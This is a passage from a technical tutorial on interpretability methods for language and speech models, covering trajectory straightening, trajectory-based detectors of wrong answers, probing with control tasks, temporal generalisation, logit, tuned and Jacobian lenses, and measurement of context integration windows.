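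In another experiment, the models received the first three tokens of a sentence and wrote the next seven, always choosing the most probable one. Activations followed straighter paths for these sentences than for the human originals. Hosseini and Fedorenko take this as perhaps the most direct evidence that models use straight paths to predict. A simpler explanation is that always picking the most probable token produces unsurprising text, and they also found that sentences with less surprising words have straighter paths in the middle layers.

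A small angle does not guarantee a good prediction either. If the states in the worked example belonged to successive words, extending the line from (1,0) through (2,0) would predict (3,0). The next state is (4,0), so the prediction is off by 1 even though the turning angle is zero.

Later tests have repeated the basic finding and narrowed its interpretation. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) found the most straightening in layers 15 to 25 of Gemma-2-27B, and less when they shuffled the tokens of each passage. They then assigned 36 words to the squares of a grid and gave the model random walks over it, written as lists of words. As the walk grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the model got better at predicting which words were neighbours, and its activations followed a straighter path over a new five-word walk. The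 correlation between straightening and the scores for neighbouring words was 0.99, but it was calculated from five context lengths, and almost anything that rises steadily with context length would correlate strongly with both.

In the same model, activation paths did not straighten consistently when the model answered questions after seeing a few examples. They straightened only where the text repeated a template, and straightening did not correlate with whether the model could do the task. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models have several ways of using context, only some of which involve straighter paths.

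In speech, Xu and colleagues found that turning angles fell by about 40 degrees through the layers of a trained WavLM but did not fall in an untrained one. The drop was smaller for reversed speech, much smaller for speech with scrambled timing, and smallest for white noise.

It is less clear whether the model uses a straight path. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports that, at the layer it calls predictive, the direction in which the state changes persists almost not at all from one word to the next. Even so, words that push the state off its recent path tend to be harder for people to process, beyond what surprisal (how improbable a word is in its context) can explain. Researchers have also used how much the state changes to predict the N400.

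Distance and angle can also peak at different words. According to *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026), activation paths straighten briefly at the last word of a sentence, both from word to word and from layer to layer. The largest change from one token to the next comes at the start of the next sentence.

### Can the shape of a path reveal a wrong answer?

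In *Truth as a Trajectory* (March 2026), Damirchi and colleagues asked whether correct and incorrect answers take different paths through a network. They attached each candidate answer to its question, ran the text through the model and saved the state at every token and layer. The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on benchmarks of commonsense reasoning, science questions and reading comprehension.

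The researchers first tried fixed measures, partly inspired by Fernando and Guitchounts's study of Llama 3.1. These included step length ("velocity"), the change in step length ("acceleration"), total path length and two kinds of curvature. Step length did best, and on some datasets it beat the model's own choice of the most probable answer. But no measure did so consistently across four benchmarks, and the results for Qwen2.5-14B were less consistent still. This was despite the researchers already knowing the right answers when they looked for rules to separate them from wrong ones.

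The two curvature measures are easy to misread. "Directional curvature" is the cosine of the turning angle, so a higher value means a straighter path, although the paper describes a higher value as a more abrupt turn. "Kinematic curvature" divides the length of the change in displacement by the squared step length, so it doesn't separate speeding up from turning. In the worked example, it is 0.25 at the second step, where the path is straight, and 0.28 at the third, where the path turns by 90 degrees.

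Damirchi and colleagues then replaced the fixed measures with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. It receives the first token's displacements through all the layers, then the second token's, and so on, and outputs a probability that the answer is correct. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it averaged 79.3% on eight other datasets, compared with 70.5% for a linear probe, a simple classifier on the state at one layer.

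Much of that gap comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The LSTM scored 96.9% on it, although a version trained on BoolQ itself reached only 85.1%. Without BoolQ, the LSTM's lead over the probe drops from 8.8 points to 4.2.

The order of the steps seems to matter. A classifier that received the same displacements but ignored their order averaged 73.2% on the other datasets after training on ARC-Challenge. The evidence that displacements work better than states is weaker. An LSTM that read the raw states did much better than the one that read displacements when both were trained on ARC-Challenge, and very slightly better with ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions. It did much worse with OpenBookQA, the third training set tested, where each question comes with a relevant fact. In tests on toxic language, displacements transferred better to a new dataset in three of four models,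 while raw states did better on the kind of data used for training.

### Adding the location back

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*, published in August 2026 by researchers at the same institute, argues that displacements alone are insufficient because the meaning of a change depends on where it starts. For example, adding the displacement (0,4) turns the state (4,0) by 45 degrees but only lengthens the state (0,4).

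Displacements leave out only the starting point. In the worked example they add up to (3,4), the last state minus the first, and adding them one at a time to the first state would give all the others. An LSTM could in principle keep such a running total, but the August results suggest that the one in these experiments does not recover enough of it.

The new detector keeps that LSTM and adds two restricted views of the state, both taken from six middle and later layers. One keeps each state's direction and discards its size. The other replaces the answer's final state with the nearest of 128 learned reference points, which keeps only its approximate location. These restrictions are meant to keep the detector from relying on an answer's wording.

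The table gives average accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B on datasets that the classifier had not trained on.

| Study and input | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: state at one layer | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| March: displacements | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| March: states at all layers | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| August: state at one layer | 64.1 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
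| August: displacements | 63.2 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| August: displacements, direction and region | 75.2 | 73.9 | 70.4 |

Displacements score much lower in the August study than in the March study. On ARC-Challenge, the LSTM scored 82.2% in March and 62.2% in August. The August study counts a question as correct only if the right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and it is unclear whether the March study used the same rule. The test datasets also differ, so comparisons within each study are safer.

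Even on those comparisons, the studies differ in how much displacements help. In the March study, displacements beat the one-layer probe by 5 to 12 points for these three training sets. In the August study, they were slightly behind the probe for ARC-Challenge and 3 to 5 points ahead for the other two. The August study also tested two other models, and displacements were level with the probe in Qwen2.5-14B and 2.5 points behind it in Qwen3-30B-A3B. But the combined detector had the best average in all three models.

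Several checks make it unlikely that the gain comes from a larger classifier. In one, an LSTM with 25.7 million parameters that read only displacements scored about ten points below the combined detector, which has 5.1 million. To see how much the LSTM depended on step length, the researchers rescaled every displacement to length 1. The LSTM's average on four reasoning datasets fell from 64.9% to 53.7% after training on ARC-Challenge, but hardly changed after training on ARC-Easy (71.7% and 71.6%). Step length can therefore carry useful information, but how much seems to depend on the training data, which fits the March finding that no fixed rule works everywhere.

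The evidence that the detector doesn't depend on wording is less convincing. A regression on the raw state explained 8.6% of the variation in an answer's wording, while regressions on each of the detector's internal summaries explained less than 1%. But the raw state has 4,096 numbers and the summaries have 32 to 256, so some of that gap may come from the difference in size.

Together, the two studies support using information from many layers, and the August results show that location adds information to displacement. It is less clear how much displacement adds to location. In a version of the detector that scores each input separately, state direction alone found the right answer to 73.2% of ARC-Challenge questions, compared with 75.1% for all three inputs combined. Displacements mattered more on VitaminC, which asks whether a passage supports a claim. They scored 60.3% alone, compared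 with 53.1% for direction alone and 65.0% for all three inputs combined.

Both studies test whether a classifier can recognise correct answers. This does not show that it can detect sound reasoning, because a model can reach a correct answer through poor reasoning. On three datasets in which the wrong options differ from the right one by a single fact, choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability worked better than the August detector. For now, the most practical conclusion is to save states rather than displacements, because an analyst can compute displacements from states later but cannot recover states from displacements without the starting point.

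## Reading what the activations contain at each step

An analyst can train a probe to find out which meaning of "bank" a state is moving towards. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property of the input from activations. Training a separate probe at each step gives a curve of how well the property can be predicted as the computation proceeds.

### Training and testing a probe

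Suppose an analyst has 1,000 sentences that contain "bank", half about rivers and half about money, and has saved the state at "bank" at all 33 depths of Llama 3.1 8B. At each depth, a linear probe gives every sentence a score

s = w·h(l) + b

where w contains one weight per unit and b is a constant. A positive score means "river". Training on 800 sentences sets w and b, and the other 200 show how well the probe does on new ones. Its score on the training sentences says almost nothing, because with 4,096 weights and only 800 sentences, a linear probe can usually separate the two groups perfectly even if the labels are random.

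Similar sentences should stay on the same side of the train/test split. If "He fished from the bank" is in the training set and "She fished from the bank" is in the test set, the probe can classify the second correctly without having learned anything that applies to other sentences about rivers.

*Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014), a paper on brain recordings, recommends scoring probes by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen river sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen money sentence, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold between the two answers, which causes problems when an analyst tests a probe at a step other than the one it was trained on.

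The starting state provides a check on the data. Llama's embedding for "bank" is the same in every sentence, so a probe at depth 0 cannot do better than chance. If it seems to, the data probably contains a mistake, such as an off-by-one position index.

Small bumps in the curve can be due to chance. With 200 test sentences, the accuracy of a useless probe varies around 50% with a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors at the 33 depths were independent, the best of 33 useless probes would reach about 57%. Picking the best depth on one set of sentences and reporting its accuracy on another keeps chance from inflating the reported peak.

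Probing results also depend on which part of a layer the activations come from. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that choosing both the layer and the module improved classification much more than choosing the best layer of the residual stream.

### Control tasks

A probe may score well because it can memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to memorise the tag for each word. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

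A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. With a hidden layer of 1,000 units, the probe scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. With only 10 hidden units, it scored 97.2% on the real tags and 80.6% on the random ones.

The control task can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 points) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, and knowing the word is enough to guess most parts of speech.

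That explanation also points to a weakness in the method, because the control score does not measure the probe alone if the activations themselves make the random tags easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its own method, which otherwise seemed selective, scored 74.48% on random tags.

The control has to test for whatever shortcut the probe could exploit. In the example, every state belongs to the word "bank", so a random tag for each word would give them all the same label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning would produce a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control therefore gave all the states at a position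 the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. At the layers the paper concentrates on, all 50 probes beat the shuffled-label control, by an average AUC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Shuffling labels does not rule out that a probe relies on vocabulary, because it also breaks the link between words and labels. Changing the vocabulary is a better test. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a probe trained on texts that only hinted at a time frame scored 99.2% at layer 26 of a small Qwen model, and still scored above 95% on texts that named the time frame in different words.

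### What the curve shows

A rise in the curve means the property has become easier for this kind of probe to find. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) checked the timing against theory in a three-layer transformer trained on artificial data from a tree-shaped process of matching depth. After layer k, a probe already did as well as theoretically possible for stage k of the calculation.

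Natural text has no such known answers to check a probe against. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) warns that the layer where a probe works best may simply be the one where the two groups of sentences it distinguishes differ most in surface form. A fall in the curve is also ambiguous, because the information may be gone or may have taken a form that a linear probe cannot read.

A network may use a property at a different step from the one at which a probe can first read it. The river meaning could be readable at layer 12 but have no effect on later computation until layer 25, or no effect at all. The network could also use it before layer 12, in a nonlinear form that the probe misses. A more powerful probe might find that form, but King and Dehaene advise against very powerful probes, which could decode even abstract information from the first visual area of the brain. That area already contains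 the information needed to recognise a face, but in a tangled form. Only an intervention on the state can show when the network uses the property.

### Trying each probe at every other step

King and Dehaene's temporal generalisation method tests whether the network keeps a property in the same form from step to step, which a probe curve does not show. The method trains a probe at each step t and scores it at every step t'. The scores form a temporal generalisation matrix, with a row for each step at which a probe was trained and a column for each step at which it was tested.

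Suppose a network has four units. At each step, one unit is high for "river" and low for "money", with some noise, and the other three contain only noise. Which unit is informative can change between steps. A probe trained at one step learns to rely on the unit that is informative at that step. Its AUC is 0.9 at any step where that unit is informative and 0.5 at all other steps.

In a lasting code, unit 1 is informative at all four steps. In a changing code, units 1, 2, 3 and 4 are informative in turn. In a returning code, the order is 1, 2, 3 and then 1 again. Each cell below lists the AUC at test steps 1 to 4.

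| Training step | Lasting code | Changing code | Returning code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 |

The ordinary probe curve is the diagonal of the matrix, where the training and test steps are the same. It is 0.9 at every step in all three cases, so it does not distinguish them. The full matrix is a solid square for the lasting code, a diagonal line for the changing code, and a diagonal line plus the two off-diagonal corners for the returning code.

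If unit 1 came back at step 4 with its sign reversed, the corner AUCs would be 0.1 instead of 0.9. An AUC far below 0.5 therefore means the information is present in reversed form. King and Dehaene list several brain studies with such reversals but do not settle what causes them.

They also found a diagonal and a square in people's responses to sounds. For about 300 milliseconds after an unexpected sound, probes could detect that it was unexpected, but each probe worked only briefly, which gave a diagonal. A later response to rare melodies gave a square. *From Thought to Action* (2025) studied people producing sentences and found changing codes at every level of language it examined, from letters upwards.

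The matrix makes sense across the layers of a transformer only because the residual stream carries each unit forward. For the same reason, a square across layers is close to what one would expect by default, so a change of code is more informative. Across the input words, each word has its own state, so a lasting code means that the network has carried the information from word to word.

### Singular and plural in a recurrent network

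*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) brought the method to language models. They studied how an LSTM with two layers of 650 units stores whether a subject is singular or plural until the verb arrives. In "The key to the cabinets over there is", the verb has to match "key", although the plural "cabinets" is closer. Their sentences had the subject at step 0, the misleading noun at step 3 and the verb at step 6.

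When the network chose the right verb, probes trained at any one of steps 1 to 5 also worked well at the others, and the probe from step 4 worked best overall. Probes trained at the subject or the verb worked poorly at other steps. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the network has at least two codes for grammatical number, a short-lived "surface" code around the subject and a "deep" code that lasts through the words between the subject and the verb.

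When the network chose the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the first two steps, before the misleading noun appeared. After that noun, their accuracy fell below chance. The probes were then usually giving the wrong number, so the states probably contained the number of the misleading noun. Giulianelli and colleagues instead say that the states no longer contained any information about number.

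The researchers then tested whether the network uses the information the probes decode. They paused it just after the subject, used the gradient of the probe's error to move the hidden state and memory cell slightly towards the correct grammatical number, and let it continue. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions with the same grammar.

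The paper calls this a large increase, but it amounts to only 3 more correct sentences out of 41 ordinary ones and 18 more out of 369 nonsense ones. The correction also relied on knowing the right answer. The result still suggests that the probes found something the network uses, although a comparison with random changes of the same size would have strengthened the evidence.

### Greek word order in a transformer

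*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) applied the method across the layers of a Greek version of Llama 3.1 8B. Greek marks a noun's role by its ending, so the subject of a clause can come before or after the verb without changing the meaning. The researchers used 128 sentences that differed only in this order. Probes trained on layers from about 5 to 19 also worked on the other layers in that range, but a probe trained on layers 20 to 31 together scored below chance on a group of early layers.

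The late probe classified almost every sentence as subject-first, including 99.3% of verb-first sentences and 98.0% of those that really were subject-first. The researchers emphasise the first figure and conclude that late layers recode word order towards the usual subject-first form. But King and Dehaene warn about this kind of bias towards one class. If every score rises by 5 between two steps, a probe will classify everything the same way even though the two groups are as far apart as before.

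The below-chance AUC is better evidence for a reversal, because adding the same amount to every score leaves AUC unchanged. However, the probes received only four numbers per sentence and layer, which summarised how the activations were distributed, so the reversal could reflect a change in the activations' overall size or spread. The signal also faded towards chance in the final layers, so part of the late probe's training data gave it little to learn from. The pattern did reappear with 1,024 sentences and in two related models. Zacharopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that only an intervention could settle the question.

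Comparing a separate probe for each step with one probe shared by all steps is quicker than computing the full matrix. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) made this comparison on a model that writes by refining its text over repeated passes. At the last pass, the shared probe identified the part of speech 60.2% of the time and the separate probe 58.6%. The shared probe should have done worse if the way the model encoded part of speech had changed a lot between passes, though it may have benefited from more training data.

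### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Probes need labels that someone has chosen in advance. A lens instead uses the model's vocabulary, so every token is a possible label. In 2020, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*. A language model turns its final state into a score for each token by normalising it and multiplying it by a matrix W_U, called the unembedding. The logit lens does the same to an earlier state:

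logit lens = softmax(W_U norm(h(l)))

Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing.

The logit lens works only if an early layer represents a word in the same way as the last layer. Suppose a model has two units and two words, and W_U scores "fish" by the value of unit 1 and "cash" by the value of unit 2. At layer 3, the model represents fish as (0,2), and later layers convert this to (2,0). Applied at layer 3, the logit lens scores "fish" at 0 and "cash" at 2, so it gives the wrong word even though the state contains the right information.

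*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls this problem representational drift. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, and it was also unreliable on another model, BLOOM. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

tuned lens = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h(l) + c_l))

Training sets the matrix A_l and the vector c_l so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible, while the model stays unchanged. In the example, training would make A_3 swap the two units. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens, and its predictions usually moved smoothly towards the final one. The features that most influenced the tuned lens's predictions also influenced the model's output.

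But a correction trained to match the model's final answer may produce that answer before the model has computed it. This is a serious drawback for studying the order of intermediate steps.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a lens at Anthropic based on what a state causes. If a state at layer l changes slightly, the final states at that position and all later ones change too. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the size and direction of those changes. The researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J_l per layer:

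Jacobian lens = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h(l)))

If J_l leaves the state unchanged, this method is the same as the logit lens. Averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt also reflects how that prompt uses a concept. The average shows which words a state tends to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and layer numbers are percentages of depth. Up to about layer 38, the lens mostly produced noise. From there to about layer 92, it showed words for concepts the model was working with, many of them in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, it showed the next token instead. The middle band was also where the top word was most likely to stay the same across neighbouring positions.

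Evaluating "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" step by step gives 21, then 42, then 49. In Claude Opus 4.5, all three numbers began to rise in the lens's ranking together after the first third of the network. They separated at about layer 71, with 21 reaching the top first and 42 about eight layers later. The answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, confirmed this order.

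Early layers may contain such concepts even though the lens output is noisy, since the lens may fail there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test without the lens. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries, then measured how close the state was to each one. In early layers, the state changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38, it was usually close to one country or the other, and a small change in the mixture could switch it. So something does change at that depth, although the test covered only country names.

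Gurnee and colleagues call the middle band a workspace, after a theory of consciousness that Stanislas Dehaene helped develop. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache comment on the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026). The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own models, but *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face's website, reproduces a small example on an open model.

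### Which of these concepts does the model use?

To test whether the model uses the concepts found in its state, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another and let the model continue. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. After "spider" was swapped for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time. Swapping the concepts worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then the number of legs.

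Other swaps were less reliable. When the researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another and asked for facts about it, only 76 of 192 trials gave the expected answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most of the failures involved concepts that the lens had shown only weakly.

A concept can be readable in several tasks but affect the output in only some of them. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or an author who wrote in it. When the model only had to continue the text, the swap had no effect, and the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

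Even a probe for a concept that the model uses may consist mostly of directions that have little effect. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for the unspoken concept and split it into a combination of directions from the lens and a remainder. The lens part made up roughly 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, and swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as intended in only 28%. This fell to 6% when the researchers held the lens directions for the concept fixed, so most of the remainder's effect had also passed through those directions.

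The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage of fixed-width lines, it broke the new line in about the right place, which requires some record of line length. But almost no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping one number's direction for another's did not move the line break. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same kind of swap changed its answer.

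## Measuring how long an input goes on influencing activations

A probe can show that the river meaning of "bank" is readable from the state at that word, but not how long the word "fished" goes on affecting later states. An activation's integration window is the stretch of input that measurably affects it. The architecture sets only an upper limit on the window, which in a transformer or a recurrent network can be the whole text so far. The actual length depends on training, so the analyst has to measure it, usually by changing part of the input and checking how far from the change the activations still differ.

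### Different beginnings, same continuation

Chien and Honey developed a way to measure how long earlier input affects brain activity. Two groups of people followed the same passage after different openings, and their responses took longer to become similar in higher brain areas. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020), Chien, Zhang and Honey applied the method to an LSTM that predicts the next word. They split a long sentence at ", and", replaced the first part with unrelated text and kept the second part. They then ran both versions through the network and recorded how much each unit's activation differed at every shared word. Any difference must come from the first part, since the second part is the same in both versions. A unit's timescale is roughly the number of words it takes for this difference to halve. If the difference is 0.8 at the first shared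 word, then 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, the timescale is 2 words.

The printed formula sets the threshold at half the difference between the starting and final values, which is the halfway point only if the final value is zero. For a unit that starts at 0.8 and ends at 0.2, the threshold is 0.3 instead of 0.5, so the formula gives a longer timescale.

The experiment used 77 sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each with 30 replacement openings. The network had two layers of 650 units, and activations converged more slowly in the second layer than in the first. In the second layer, about 70% of units had timescales under 3 words and about 13% had timescales over 7 words. A few units' activations still differed strongly between openings after 20 words. Two units that earlier research had linked to singular and plural had timescales of about 3 words, and one linked to syntax had a timescale of about 7 words.

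Timescales measured on Wikipedia text had a correlation of 0.82 with the originals, and those measured with the split at the 15th word had a correlation of 0.83. But when the first part ended in a full stop, most units had timescales near zero, so the network seems to discard most of its context at the end of a sentence.

Another check is harder to interpret. Shuffling the words of the opening gave most units about the same timescale as replacing the opening, and Chien and colleagues conclude that these units mainly register which words occurred. But a unit that registered only which words occurred would hardly react to shuffling, so the result could equally mean that these units are sensitive to word order.

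### One segment in two contexts

The time two responses take to converge does not directly show how much input a response needs. To measure that, the analyst has to vary the length of the shared input. Norman-Haignere, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Multiscale temporal integration organizes hierarchical computation in human auditory cortex*, did this with brain recordings, and Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani (2021), in *Understanding Adaptive, Multiscale Temporal Integration in Deep Speech Recognition Systems*, used the same method on networks:

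1. Cut thousands of speech segments of one length, such as 160 milliseconds.
2. Join them in a random order, then again in a different order, so that every segment has new neighbours.
3. Run both recordings through the network and line up a unit's responses at the start of each segment.
4. At each moment after the start, correlate the responses from the first recording with those from the second, across all segments.
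5. Repeat with other lengths, and find the shortest one at which the highest correlation reaches 0.75.

If a segment is shorter than the integration window, its neighbours always affect the response and lower the correlation. If it is longer, the whole window falls inside the segment at some moment, and the correlation approaches 1. The 0.75 threshold is a convention, and a higher one gives longer windows.

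Keshishian and colleagues tested 23 lengths, from 20 milliseconds to 2.48 seconds, on DeepSpeech2, a speech recognition network with two convolutional layers followed by five recurrent ones. The median window grew from 58 milliseconds in the first layer to 592 in the last recurrent layer. In an untrained copy, the medians for the recurrent layers were all between 167 and 204 milliseconds. Training therefore shortened the windows in early layers and lengthened them in later ones.

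The researchers also slowed the speech down to see whether a window covers a fixed time or a fixed amount of speech. They computed

adaptation index = (relative change in window) / (relative change in speech duration)

An index of 0 means that the window stays the same length when the speed of speech changes, and an index of 1 means that it scales with the sounds and words. If speech lasts 20% longer and the window grows from 500 to 584 milliseconds, or 16.8%, the index is 0.84. For slowed speech, the median index rose from 0.19 in the first recurrent layer to 0.84 in the third. For sped-up speech, it rose from 0.21 to 0.63. A purely convolutional network showed the same trend more weakly. Human auditory cortex seems to behave differently, since Neuroscience News reports that its window stayed the same length in a later study by the same group.

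A related method scrambles the input in chunks of increasing size and takes a layer's window to be the chunk size at which scrambling no longer affects its activations. With this method, *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* (2026) found windows of about 1 symbol in the first layer of a small network and about 110 in the fourth.

### Swapping one word in a large language model

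Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, used a simpler test. They changed a single word in a 600-word text, usually to another word that was likely in that place, and measured how much each unit's activation changed at that word and at every later one. Averaging over many texts and swaps gives the influence of a word as a function of the distance Δ, which they scaled to 1 at Δ = 0. The best fit was a mixture of two curves:

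influence(Δ) ≈ c(Δ + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c)e^(−bΔ)

The first term is a power law, which falls slowly at long distances, and the second is an exponential, which falls by the same factor at every step. The number c sets the balance between them.

In the 12-layer GPT-2, the median of b fell from 4.39 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 6. After one word, the exponential part drops to about 1% at layer 2 but only to about half at layer 6. The power law also decayed more slowly in later layers, with a falling from 1.02 in layer 3 to 0.51 in layer 12, and its share c rose from 0.11 in layer 1 to 0.27 in layer 11. A word 100 positions back has an influence of about 0.001 with the early values of c and a, and about 0.026 with the late values. This comparison is rough because the medians come from different layers.

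Windows also lengthened with depth in LLaMA, a larger model, and in RoBERTa, which uses context from both directions. In an untrained GPT-2, the windows were flat except for a peak at the swapped word. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar trend in Llama 3.2-1B by instead estimating how much information a state contains. The estimate rose with the number of preceding words and then levelled off, with the levelling off coming later in deeper layers.

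### Why the shape of the window matters

Compare an exponential window of scale 10, where an input k positions back has weight e^(−k/10), with a window where it has weight 1/k.

| Positions back | e^(−k/10) | 1/k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

The 1/k window gives an input 100 positions back about 200 times as much weight as the exponential window does. Each input that far back still has little weight, but in a text of 1,000 words, all the inputs more than 100 positions back together make up 31% of the total weight in the 1/k window and less than 0.01% in the exponential one.

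Summarising a window by the distance at which it halves would give the opposite impression. The exponential takes 7 positions to halve, while the 1/k window halves between the first position and the second. A half-life is therefore a good summary only when the windows have similar shapes, and plotting the whole curve on a logarithmic scale helps.

The tail can also affect performance. *VORT* (2026) built exponential and power-law memory into small models and tested them on information more than 2,000 positions back. The exponential model scored 58.4% and the power-law model 82.7%. The experiment was small and the windows were fixed by design, so it does not show which shape a trained network will develop.

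### Cutting the input and using gradients

*Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (Meng, Goldwater and Tang, 2025) applies two other tests to speech transformers. The first removes all sound outside a window and checks whether the state at the centre changes. In HuBERT, a probe for speech sounds did about as well with a 2-second window as with the full recording, but the states themselves changed little only once the window reached about 4 seconds. Meng and colleagues put the effective context at about 2 seconds on either side. The average recording was 7.8 seconds long.

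The second test again uses the Jacobian, this time to relate a state to small changes in the sound at each moment. It needs no cuts and gives the full shape of the window. Keshishian and colleagues caution that in a strongly nonlinear network the effect of a tiny change may be a poor guide to the effect of a large one, so it is reassuring when the two tests agree. In HuBERT, both indicated a fairly short context, which by the Jacobian measure lengthened until about layer 7 and then levelled off.

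HuBERT's short context means it could run on live speech without retraining. The model normally receives a whole recording at once, but limiting it to 400 milliseconds of sound beyond the current moment raised the probe's error rate only from 11.9% to 12.5%.

### Splitting activations into slow and fast parts

Researchers can use signal processing to study timescales without changing the input. They treat one unit's activations along a text as a signal and split it into slow and fast parts. Suppose the activations over eight words are 3, 5, 3, 5, 7, 9, 7 and 9. The slow part is roughly 4 for the first four words and 8 for the rest, and the fast part alternates between −1 and +1. The slow part might follow the topic while the fast part follows individual words.

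Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, made this split with the discrete cosine transform, which writes a signal of N values as a sum of cosine waves. The weight of wave k is

f(k) = Σ x(n) cos[π(n + ½)k/N]

where x(n) is the activation at token n, counting from 0. Setting some of the weights to zero and reversing the transform leaves only the chosen speeds. The researchers did this for every unit in the last layer of BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, and then trained probes on the filtered activations.

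Wave k completes k/2 cycles over a text of N tokens, so its period is 2N/k tokens. The periods printed in the paper are about four times too short for most bands. The paper gives periods of 1 to 2 tokens for its fastest band, but a signal with one value per token cannot show a period below 2 tokens. The table gives the printed and corrected periods for texts of 512 tokens.

| Band | Values of k | Printed period | Period from the formula | Task with the best probe in this band |
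|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 130–511 | 1–2 | 2–8 | Part of speech |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | 2–8 | 8–30 | None |
| Mid | 9–33 | 8–32 | 31–114 | Type of utterance, such as an apology |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | 32–256 | 128–512 | None |
| Low | 0–1 | 256 or more | 1,024 or more | Topic |

The order of the tasks is as expected, but the corrected periods weaken the match between bands and units such as words or sentences.

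For topics, the low band even beat the unfiltered activations. But the low band is close to an average over the whole text, so this does not mean that each state in BERT contains a clear record of the topic. The filter brings information from other tokens, including later ones, into each activation, so filtered activations are unsuitable for finding when something first appears. Sharp cut-offs between bands can also produce ripples on both sides of a sudden change. Tamkin and colleagues mention that gentler filters reduce such artefacts.

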